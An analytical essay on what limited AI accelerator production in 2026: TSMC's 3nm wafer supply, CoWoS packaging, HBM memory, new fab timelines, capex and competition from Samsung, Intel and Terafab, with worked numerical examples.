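In March 2026 SemiAnalysis thought N3 wafers were the scarcest of the three. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was holding his customers back. By late October SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had requests for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply.

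### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company gets 10 accelerators' worth of dies from each N3 wafer, and each accelerator takes one packaging slot and eight HBM stacks. Its output is

finished accelerators = the smallest of (wafers × 10, packaging slots, HBM stacks / 8).

The company starts with 1,000 wafers, 9,000 packaging slots and 64,000 HBM stacks.

| Change | Wafers allow | Packaging allows | HBM allows | Finished accelerators |
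|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% more wafers | 12,500 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 25% more HBM | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 25% more HBM and packaging | 10,000 | 11,250 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The extra wafers in the second row don't increase output. The company already had dies for 2,000 accelerators it couldn't finish, and now it has dies for 4,500. Extra HBM does increase output, but only until packaging capacity runs out.

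Real production is less rigid, because a company can put less memory on each accelerator or use a different kind of packaging. It also needs the inputs at different times, since wafers take months to make.

### Why SemiAnalysis named wafers in March

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS, TSMC's packaging for AI chips, as "tight but easing". They explained that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to make, because extra packaging lines would have no dies to package.

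If TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match its wafer output, though, it never has much packaging capacity to spare. A few per cent more N3 wafers than planned, or a few more large packages, would make packaging the limit again.

TSMC's forecasts on its January call suggest that it was aiming for this kind of balance. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that advanced packaging had brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025 and would bring in a low-teens percentage in 2026. If total revenue grew by nearly 30%, as TSMC then expected, packaging revenue would rise by roughly half to two-thirds. TSMC expected its AI accelerator revenue to grow at a similar rate, averaging a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year.

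Demand then outran the plan. By October TSMC had raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44%, according to 张.

### Why Wei named packaging in July

Macquarie analyst Arthur Lai asked on TSMC's July call about competition from Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology. Wei answered that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the alternative because it would let TSMC sell more wafers, which are most of its business.

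Wei had a motive for saying this, since a company with full packaging lines can appear unworried about a competitor. But he also admitted that TSMC was holding its own customers back, and later reports support him. In September, for example, Chen reported that CoWoS was still in short supply.

Wei and SemiAnalysis may both be right if conditions changed between March and July. TSMC's N3 revenue grew quickly in the second and third quarters, so many more dies were reaching the packaging lines by summer. If TSMC had planned its packaging capacity around a lower wafer forecast, the extra wafers would have made packaging scarce.

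It is also possible that wafers and packaging were both tight all along. In October 2025 TSMC already described its wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of that quarter's call. Wei said in July that the bottleneck was sometimes wafer production and sometimes packaging, and that TSMC spent money on whichever tools were short.

The limit can also differ between customers. Nvidia's Rubin depends heavily on CoWoS, so a CoWoS shortage directly limits its output. Google and Amazon package some of their accelerators with EMIB, which doesn't use CoWoS capacity, so Google could be short of N3 wafers while Nvidia has N3 dies waiting for packaging. Data-centre processors such as Nvidia's Vera don't use HBM, so an HBM shortage wouldn't stop Nvidia from making more of them.

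The change in conditions probably explains more of the disagreement, because Wei was speaking about his customers in general.

### Packaging outside TSMC

CoWoS has substitutes, as TSMC has outsourced some of the work to specialist packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor. Chiam and colleagues reported that Nvidia had gone to Amkor to package H200 chips for China, and Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the packaging companies were expanding. But the H200 is an older Nvidia chip, so packaging it doesn't show that Amkor could package Rubin chips in large numbers.

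In the original form of CoWoS, the dies share a large slice of silicon, called an interposer, which carries the wiring between them. Intel's EMIB instead uses small silicon bridges, embedded in the package underneath only where two dies need to exchange data. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through those bridges.

Chiam and colleagues wrote that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were adopting EMIB "to different degrees" but gave no volumes, so it is hard to know how much CoWoS capacity this frees. Designers choose a package long before production, so EMIB is more useful for their next accelerators than for those already on sale. I-Connect007 reported in September that TrendForce expected CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS, to remain the mainstream packaging for AI chips through 2028.

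TSMC has also sought outside help with interposers. In October GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement to supply TSMC from its New York factory, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* confirms that the parts are for CoWoS.

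This agreement won't help soon, because GlobalFoundries doesn't plan to start increasing production until the first half of 2028. It is also fairly small, averaging $400 million a year, or about 5% of TSMC's 2025 CoWoS revenue on the lower of SemiAnalysis's two figures. It suggests that TSMC expects to need more packaging capacity for years, although TSMC may also want American production for its American customers.

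Larger packages will take up some of any new capacity. Wei said in October that TSMC was producing packages five times as large as a reticle-sized die, and was developing versions nine and 14 times as large. The largest would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, a sixth of a wafer, so a packaging line handling the same number of wafers would turn out far fewer of them. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, but Wei said in July that its new production line needed about another year to mature.

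### How much memory capacity HBM uses

SemiAnalysis titled its discussion of memory "Memory The Next Biggest Constraint". Chiam and colleagues argued that if AI companies got more N3 wafers, they would quickly need more HBM too.

Memory companies make HBM in the same kind of factory as ordinary DRAM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. SemiAnalysis expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E.

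Part of the reason is that HBM dies lose space to the vertical connections through the stack. Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working, about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, compared with 92% of eight-layer stacks.

AI companies were also putting more HBM on each accelerator. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis expected Rubin Ultra, a later version, to have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia also wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, which memory companies found hard to achieve with acceptable yields. SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to that speed than Micron, so Nvidia couldn't count on being able to use all the HBM4 the industry made.

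SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer products would free about 27,690 million gigabits of memory, equal to 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. But the wafers used to make that much ordinary memory would make only a quarter to a third as much HBM, or about 20–27% of HBM demand. SemiAnalysis's base case was a smaller fall of 10–15%, which it believed memory companies had already planned for.

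These figures put HBM demand at about 34,600 million gigabits, or 9% of all DRAM bits. Making that much HBM would take 22–28% of the memory industry's wafers, at three to four times the wafer capacity per bit of other DRAM.

### Why memory companies might prefer ordinary memory

Memory companies used to have a clear reason to move wafers to HBM: it was more profitable than ordinary DRAM. By March, ordinary DRAM prices had risen so much that profit margins on it were close to or higher than those on HBM already under contract. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more to get additional HBM.

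Dylan Patel's estimate for the DRAM in an iPhone implies a price rise from roughly $4 to $12.50 a gigabyte. If HBM4 takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, it has to sell for about $50 a gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Rubin's 288 gigabytes would then cost $14,400, compared with $4,800 if HBM4 only had to match revenue at the old phone-memory price. Stacking would add to the cost, but a memory company might accept a lower price in exchange for a long contract.

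An AI company can probably afford higher memory prices more easily than a phone company can. But paying more mainly moves wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, and AI servers need ordinary memory as well. Nvidia's Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

### HBM supply in late 2026

SK Hynix's third-quarter results show how scarce memory had become. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported that the company's revenue had risen 328% in a year and that its operating profit was 80% of revenue. The company expected the global memory shortage to last through 2030.

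SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). It counted orders that it was still negotiating as sold. Its long-term agreements with 14 customers covered just over half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years, set a price range and require deposits or similar guarantees.

SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than double what it could supply. Those customers may have exaggerated, as Wei suspected his own of doing, or asked Samsung and Micron for some of the same memory. The deposits are better evidence of real demand, because an AI company loses money if it pays a deposit and then doesn't need the memory. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, saw the agreements as a sign that the memory industry was moving away from its usual boom-and-bust cycle, at least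 for now.

Memory supply was growing. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reported that SK Hynix's M15X factory would reach full capacity by the end of the year and that its HBM4 yields were above target. It also cited an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. If so, SK Hynix's order book gives an incomplete picture of the market. But SK Hynix had already finished negotiating HBM volumes and prices for 2027, so an AI company that later gained extra N3 wafers might struggle to buy enough memory from SK Hynix to match them.

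HBM supply could be a serious obstacle to SemiAnalysis's 2027 projection, which implies that AI's use of N3 wafers will nearly double. If AI companies also needed twice as much HBM, the extra HBM would take up nearly 30% of the DRAM industry's 2026 wafer capacity, assuming the four-to-one ratio. SK Hynix expected the DRAM industry to be able to meet only about 25% growth in demand in 2027. By this rough calculation, HBM would take up about all of that growth, leaving little or none for ordinary memory.

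### Power and data centres

A shortage of electricity for data centers doesn't stop TSMC from making chips, but it can leave finished chips in storage. In January Wei said he had asked a cloud company about this. It told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei then said the limit was TSMC's wafer supply, "not the power consumption", and added "Not yet".

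A cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to tell its supplier that everything else is ready. TSMC did some of its own checking on suppliers of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no serious problem. Its assessment was still positive in October, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

SK Hynix similarly expected the power capacity that cloud companies had secured to grow by more than 100% in 2027, while their capital spending grew by more than 60%. Both TSMC and SK Hynix sell chips and would like investors to believe that customers can use them. In March, SemiAnalysis still counted data centres and power among the major constraints. Individual projects can run late, but there is little sign here that power was limiting the number of AI chips made in 2026.

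Other shortages can hold up production too. Wei said in July that chip-testing machines and the power-management chips used in AI data centres were in short supply. TSMC makes those power-management chips on much older processes, so extra N3 capacity would not increase their supply.

### Signs that memory is now the tightest limit

Some customers had begun to change their accelerators to use less HBM. SK Hynix said these customers were considering stacks of eight layers instead of 12 to build more accelerators from a limited supply. 董 reported a rumour that Nvidia was one of them and had also lowered its speed requirement for HBM4.

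If each accelerator keeps the same number of stacks, switching from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks lets the same memory dies supply 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. For example, 96 dies make eight 12-layer stacks, enough for one accelerator that uses eight stacks, or 12 eight-layer stacks, enough for one and a half. The loss of memory would be smaller with HBM4E, whose dies hold more. If each held a third more than an HBM4 die, an eight-layer stack would have 11% less memory than a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

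A company would have little reason to do this if N3 wafers or packaging limited its output, because it would make the same number of accelerators with less memory on each. **The change therefore suggests that HBM was the tightest limit for at least some accelerators by late 2026.** The evidence isn't conclusive, since eight-layer stacks are also cheaper and easier to make. SK Hynix was answering investors who worried that shorter stacks would hurt its sales, so it had an interest in presenting them as a sign of strong demand.

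There is less evidence that the packaging shortage got worse after July. TSMC's inventory fell from 87 days' worth at the end of June to 82 at the end of September, which the company attributed mainly to higher wafer shipments. Inventory should have risen if N3 dies had piled up at TSMC waiting for CoWoS. The drop is only weak evidence, because the figure covers the whole company and some dies may have been waiting elsewhere.

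N3 wafers were still scarce, and they are harder to replace than the other inputs. A designer can use shorter HBM stacks or switch the next accelerator to EMIB packaging, but moving a chip to Intel's or Samsung's manufacturing process means redesigning it. If accelerator makers can't use some of their wafers, TSMC could also give those wafers to companies making data-centre processors and network switches, which don't need HBM.

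If TSMC didn't do that, a memory shortage could help phone and PC companies get wafers. Suppose a shortage of HBM kept AI companies from using 10% of the N3 wafers that SemiAnalysis projected for them in 2027. AI's share would fall from 86% to about 77%, and other customers would have about 60% more N3 wafers than SemiAnalysis projected.

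## How fast 3nm supply can catch up with demand

A memory shortage could ease the pressure on N3 only for a while. To end the shortage, TSMC has to make more N3 wafers, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that it wouldn't be able to meet demand for two years. TSMC could order more tools, but it had too few cleanrooms to put them in. Chiam and colleagues blamed this on TSMC's capital expenditure (capex, mainly spending on factories and tools), which didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

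That peak was $36.3 billion in 2022. Capex then fell to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, and rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested in April that cleanroom space was holding TSMC back, Wei didn't disagree. He said TSMC was speeding up both its cleanrooms and its tool purchases.

### From groundbreaking to full output

Wei said on TSMC's April call that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up from the first wafers to full capacity. A factory running at full capacity in 2027 must therefore have been started three to five years earlier, between 2022 and 2024. For much of that time, TSMC was cutting its capital spending and using N3 mostly to make chips for Apple.

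The time a new factory takes to reach full output matters almost as much as the time it takes to build. If output rises evenly over 12 months, the factory makes half as many wafers in its first year as in a year at full capacity. If the rise takes 24 months, it makes a quarter as many.

In July Wei gave a longer figure, five to seven years, for TSMC's future A14 process, but that includes developing the process, which TSMC has already done for N3.

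### The new 3nm factories

TSMC normally stops expanding a process at its planned size, probably because its biggest customers move on, though Wei didn't give a reason in April. A factory ordered at the height of demand for N3 might open just as Apple and Nvidia were moving to the next process.

Wei dropped the practice for N3 in April and announced three factories. One in Tainan would start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan mainly for its newest process, which must stay close to its research teams. This helps explain why two of the three factories are abroad.

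The Tainan and Arizona dates are too early for factories started in April 2026. Tainan was due to begin production nine to 14 months after the announcement, while Wei said that construction alone takes at least two years. The Arizona building was already finished. In Kumamoto, TSMC had chosen 3nm for a second factory it was already planning. **TSMC seems to have found most of its early N3 space by using buildings that were already under way.**

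SemiAnalysis tracks factory construction, so its forecast may have already counted the Tainan building in March, before TSMC announced what the building was for.

In October Wei added a second new factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. He also brought production in Arizona forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's transcript. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu took the extra factory as a sign of confidence that AI demand would last for years.

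The second Tainan factory is also on a fast schedule, 15 to 20 months from announcement to production. Local government may help a little. *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套* (蔡, 2026) reported that the city had promised to speed up permits and help with land, water and electricity. Even with a cooperative city, TSMC took about half a year to get a land contract for a separate 2nm factory, from its construction team's visit to the mayor in late 2025 to the signing in June 2026.

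### Spending in 2026

TSMC (2026) set a capex budget of $52–56 billion in January. In April it expected to spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion. In October it kept the July range but raised its revenue forecast.

Part of the increase will cover higher tool prices rather than extra capacity. On TSMC's July call, Wei named rising demand as the main reason for the new budget and higher tool prices as the second. If tools had become 5% more expensive, for example, about $3 billion of the new budget would go to the price increase. The budget also covers N2, packaging and older processes, and TSMC doesn't publish N3's share.

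TSMC spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters, a total of $40.6 billion. To reach its budget, it would have to spend $19–23 billion in the fourth, far more than in any earlier quarter. That is possible, since payments for tools can bunch together, but late deliveries could push some of the spending into 2027. Tools that arrive in December won't produce many finished chips until well into 2027.

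Analysts expected another large increase in 2027. 张 cited forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. TSMC gave no number beyond 2026. Most of that money would come too late to affect N3 output in 2027.

### Converting 5nm lines

TSMC can add N3 capacity faster by converting 5nm lines than by constructing a new building, because the cleanroom already exists and the two processes share many types of tool. TSMC still has to add or replace some tools and check that the converted line makes good N3 wafers. Focus Taiwan also reported these conversions in April.

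A converted line makes fewer wafers, however. WikiChip Fuse's figures imply that N5 has about 14 layers printed with EUV light, compared with 19 for N3E. If the EUV machines limit output, a line that made 10,000 N5 wafers a month could make only about 7,400 N3E wafers (10,000 × 14/19). TSMC can make up the difference by buying more EUV machines or by having another factory print some of the layers.

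Converting 5nm lines to 3nm also takes wafers from 5nm customers, including Nvidia, which needs them for Blackwell. TSMC's 5nm revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 7% higher than a year earlier, though slightly lower than in the second quarter. So TSMC doesn't seem to have given up much 5nm production by then, unless higher prices made up for lost volume. The best time to convert more lines would be 2027, as Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Rubin.

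### What can arrive in time for 2027

TSMC hasn't published the size of its new factories. The table assumes that each will make 30,000 wafers a month at full capacity, that production starts in the middle of the announced period, and that output rises evenly to full capacity, over two years for the lower figures and one year for the higher ones.

| Factory | Assumed start | N3 wafers in 2027 | N3 wafers in 2028 |
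|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, announced in April | April 2027 | 50,000–100,000 | 225,000–350,000 |
| Arizona | mid-August 2027 | 13,000–25,000 | 160,000–290,000 |
| Tainan, announced in October | April 2028 | 0 | 50,000–100,000 |
| Kumamoto | July 2028 | 0 | 23,000–45,000 |
| Total | | about 60,000–125,000 | about 460,000–785,000 |

The new factories add little output in 2027, even on the faster ramp. Moving Arizona's schedule about six weeks earlier adds at most 14,000 wafers that year, well under 1% of N3 output.

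Existing lines matter much more than the new factories. If TSMC keeps up the 180,000 wafers a month that TrendForce reported for late 2026, it will make 2.16 million in 2027. Converting lines that make 20,000 N5 wafers a month would add about 180,000 N3 wafers if the work were finished by January, or 90,000 if it were spread evenly over the year. Together with the new factories, the total would be 2.3 to 2.5 million, 19–27% more than in 2026. TSMC could add a few per cent more by getting extra wafers out of its existing tools, but TrendForce's 180,000 may already include some conversions.

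Suppose SemiAnalysis counted only the 2.16 million wafers from existing lines. Its 86% share for AI would then leave about 300,000 wafers for phones, PCs and other products. On the higher estimates, TSMC would make about 305,000 more wafers than SemiAnalysis expected. **If half of those went to non-AI customers, AI's share would still be about 82%.** Non-AI customers would probably get less than half, since Wei said AI was the reason for the expansion.

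N2 could help phone companies more. Wei said in October that TSMC's annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027, so a phone company with an N2 design ready might get wafers there that it couldn't get on N3.

In 2028, the new factories could make 460,000 to 785,000 wafers. On these assumptions, N3 output that year would be roughly 40–60% above its 2026 level. If N3 demand started 40% above supply in 2026, the middle of the range that analysts assumed in July, and then stopped growing, TSMC would catch up during 2028, about when SemiAnalysis expected. If demand instead grew 15% a year, it would be 85% above 2026 supply by 2028, and TSMC would still be short.

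Wei said in April that he expected supply to stay very tight, and in July that demand would be strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. The shortage might ease sooner on N3 than on TSMC's other advanced processes, because the next accelerators will move to N2 and its successors.

### Whether TSMC built too little

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that TSMC's caution holds back the AI industry. TSMC pays for idle factories if it builds too much, but most of the loss from building too little falls on Nvidia, the cloud companies and others who could have sold more. Thompson thinks customers should help Intel and Samsung become serious alternatives, since competition would give TSMC a stronger reason to build.

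A standard model from economics shows why both sides can be reasonable. Let M be the profit TSMC loses when it lacks capacity for a wafer that a customer wants, and C the cost of capacity for a wafer that nobody wants. TSMC should keep building until

chance that capacity is sufficient = M / (M + C).

Suppose M is $10,000 and C is $7,000. TSMC should then build enough capacity to meet demand 59% of the time. But if each missing wafer also costs Nvidia and the cloud companies $90,000 in lost profit, the best capacity for the industry as a whole would meet demand 93% of the time. These dollar amounts are invented, but an AI wafer is probably worth far more to TSMC's customers than to TSMC. TSMC could therefore forecast demand well and still build less than its customers want.

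Customers could change this by sharing the risk. If they paid deposits that covered $5,000 of the $7,000, TSMC would want enough capacity to meet demand 83% of the time. SK Hynix already had similar terms with its memory customers.

TSMC's spending partly supports Thompson. In 2022 its capex was nearly half of its revenue. The midpoint of its 2026 capex budget is about 35% of its expected revenue of $176 billion. TSMC is spending more than ever, but its revenue has grown faster. Huang, its finance chief, told analysts in April that revenue would keep growing faster than capex over the next several years if TSMC did its job right. That is good news for investors, but customers waiting for wafers may think TSMC is building too little.

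Comparing these percentages isn't entirely fair, because TSMC has also been able to charge more and run its factories harder. A large N3 expansion would also have been hard to justify in 2022 or 2023, when AI demand for the process was still small and phone and PC sales were weak. Chiam and colleagues wrote in 2026, when they already knew how demand had turned out.

Wei's defence was his July remark about customers' forecasts, that "all the truth together is not a truth". The remark explains why TSMC discounts those forecasts, but doesn't show that it discounted them by the right amount. TSMC was evidently too cautious at the start of 2026, since it has repeatedly raised its budget and revenue forecast during the year.

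Wei's remarks about competition changed over the year. In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether TSMC would spend more to stop customers going elsewhere. Wei answered that TSMC planned around its customers' demand, not its competitors. In July, he said that TSMC considers competition whenever it thinks about business. By October, he was telling analysts that TSMC did not intend to leave business for rivals, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*. Thompson would expect this change if rivals were becoming more credible, but TSMC was also seeing more demand by then, so competition may not be the cause.

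### The risk of double ordering

During a shortage, a company may exaggerate its orders to get a bigger allocation, or place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Both practices make the shortage look worse than it is.

Companies can't easily order the same chip from two foundries on an advanced process, because they would have to design it twice. But orders can also overlap when chip designers compete for the same sales. Suppose cloud companies will buy 100 accelerators, and three designers each have good reason to expect half of the sales. Together they order enough wafers for 150. They all order in good faith, but at least one will sell fewer than it expected. This is probably close to what Wei meant.

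Duplicate orders can leave TSMC with a surplus when supply improves, even if real demand doesn't fall. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers and has orders for 140, of which 20 are duplicates, so real demand is 120. If it expands to 140, customers no longer fear a shortage and cancel the duplicates, and a seventh of its capacity sits idle.

TSMC has been through this kind of reversal before. During the 2021 shortage, it announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years. It spent about $97 billion, and demand for phone and PC chips fell sharply before the three years were over.

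TSMC's checks on data centres can identify chips that would end up in storage, but they are less useful for judging whether AI companies will earn enough to keep buying. On the October call, Laura Chen of Citigroup listed recent funding problems among the things that could cause overcapacity in the supply chain. A half-built data centre is good evidence that its owner needs chips in 2027, but much weaker evidence of demand in 2029, when TSMC's newest factories will reach full output.

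### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

N3's customers don't have an easy alternative. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, put it more strongly, describing N3 as having "ZERO competition" among contract chipmakers. Wei said switching chipmakers takes about five years, because a chip designer has to learn a new process, make test chips and wait for capacity. He has an interest in making TSMC sound hard to leave, and a company that already works with Samsung could move faster.

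Tesla is one such company. In July 2025, Samsung agreed to make AI chips for it at a new factory in Taylor, Texas, under a contract worth $16.5 billion through 2033. That is a large order for Samsung, but TSMC earns about $13 billion from N3 in a single quarter. The contract also covers a future chip, so it doesn't free N3 wafers Tesla was already using.

Samsung also makes Nvidia's LPU, a chip from a business Nvidia acquired that is used to run AI models. Charles Shi of Needham said this was perhaps Samsung's first real success in AI chips. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next version. So Samsung can take some AI orders but may have trouble keeping them.

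Intel is both a customer and a rival of TSMC, and Wei called it "formidable". SemiAnalysis expected Intel to take some of the orders that TSMC couldn't fill. Intel might ease the shortage soonest by moving more of its own PC chips off N3, since no other company would have to redesign anything. Bringing new customers into its factories would take longer.

The most ambitious alternative is Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory. In April Wei responded to the plan by saying there were "no shortcuts". By October he was discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that TSMC was evaluating the idea. According to 张's transcript, Wei's condition was that TSMC operate the factory. TSMC had also sent a team to Texas to look at possible sites of its own.

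TSMC may be interested because someone else would help pay for a building. Such a deal would shift some of the risk to a customer, as deposits do. But the talks were at an early stage, and on Wei's timetable a factory begun at the end of 2026 wouldn't reach full output before about 2030.

### Lithography machines as the next limit

Cleanroom space should become less of a problem as the current projects finish. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March, Dylan Patel argued that the supply of EUV machines would then limit AI chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and its specialist suppliers can't expand quickly, so even a chipmaker with enough cleanroom space and money would have to wait for them.

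SemiAnalysis's older figures imply that one EUV machine can make 45,000 to 52,500 exposures a month. A factory making 30,000 N3E wafers a month, with 19 exposures on each, would need 11 to 13 machines. At $150 million each, they would cost less than $2 billion, a small part of TSMC's budget. All four new N3 factories together would need 44 to 52. Newer machines are faster, so the real number may be lower, but N2 factories and memory companies also need EUV machines.

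These numbers also make converting 5nm lines to N3 more attractive, because those lines already have EUV machines and TSMC doesn't have to buy a full new set.

Huang told analysts in July that TSMC didn't "foresee any bottlenecks" in its expansion, because it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that tool supply was tight, but said TSMC was prepared. This doesn't prove Patel right, since Huang was talking about tools in general, and TSMC is a large customer that suppliers would try hardest to satisfy. A shortage of EUV machines might hurt Samsung, Intel and Terafab first, and leave AI companies even more dependent on TSMC.

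ASML announced an expansion of its capacity to make EUV machines for 2028 on the day before TSMC's July call, according to Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley. Chan worried that TSMC's rivals would buy the extra machines. TSMC doesn't plan to use ASML's next generation, known as high-NA EUV, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough. High-NA machines print finer patterns but cover only half the area in one exposure, which is awkward for accelerator dies that already fill the whole area an ordinary EUV machine exposes. For the rest of the decade, then, TSMC's 3nm output will depend on how many ordinary EUV machines ASML can build and how many of them TSMC can get.
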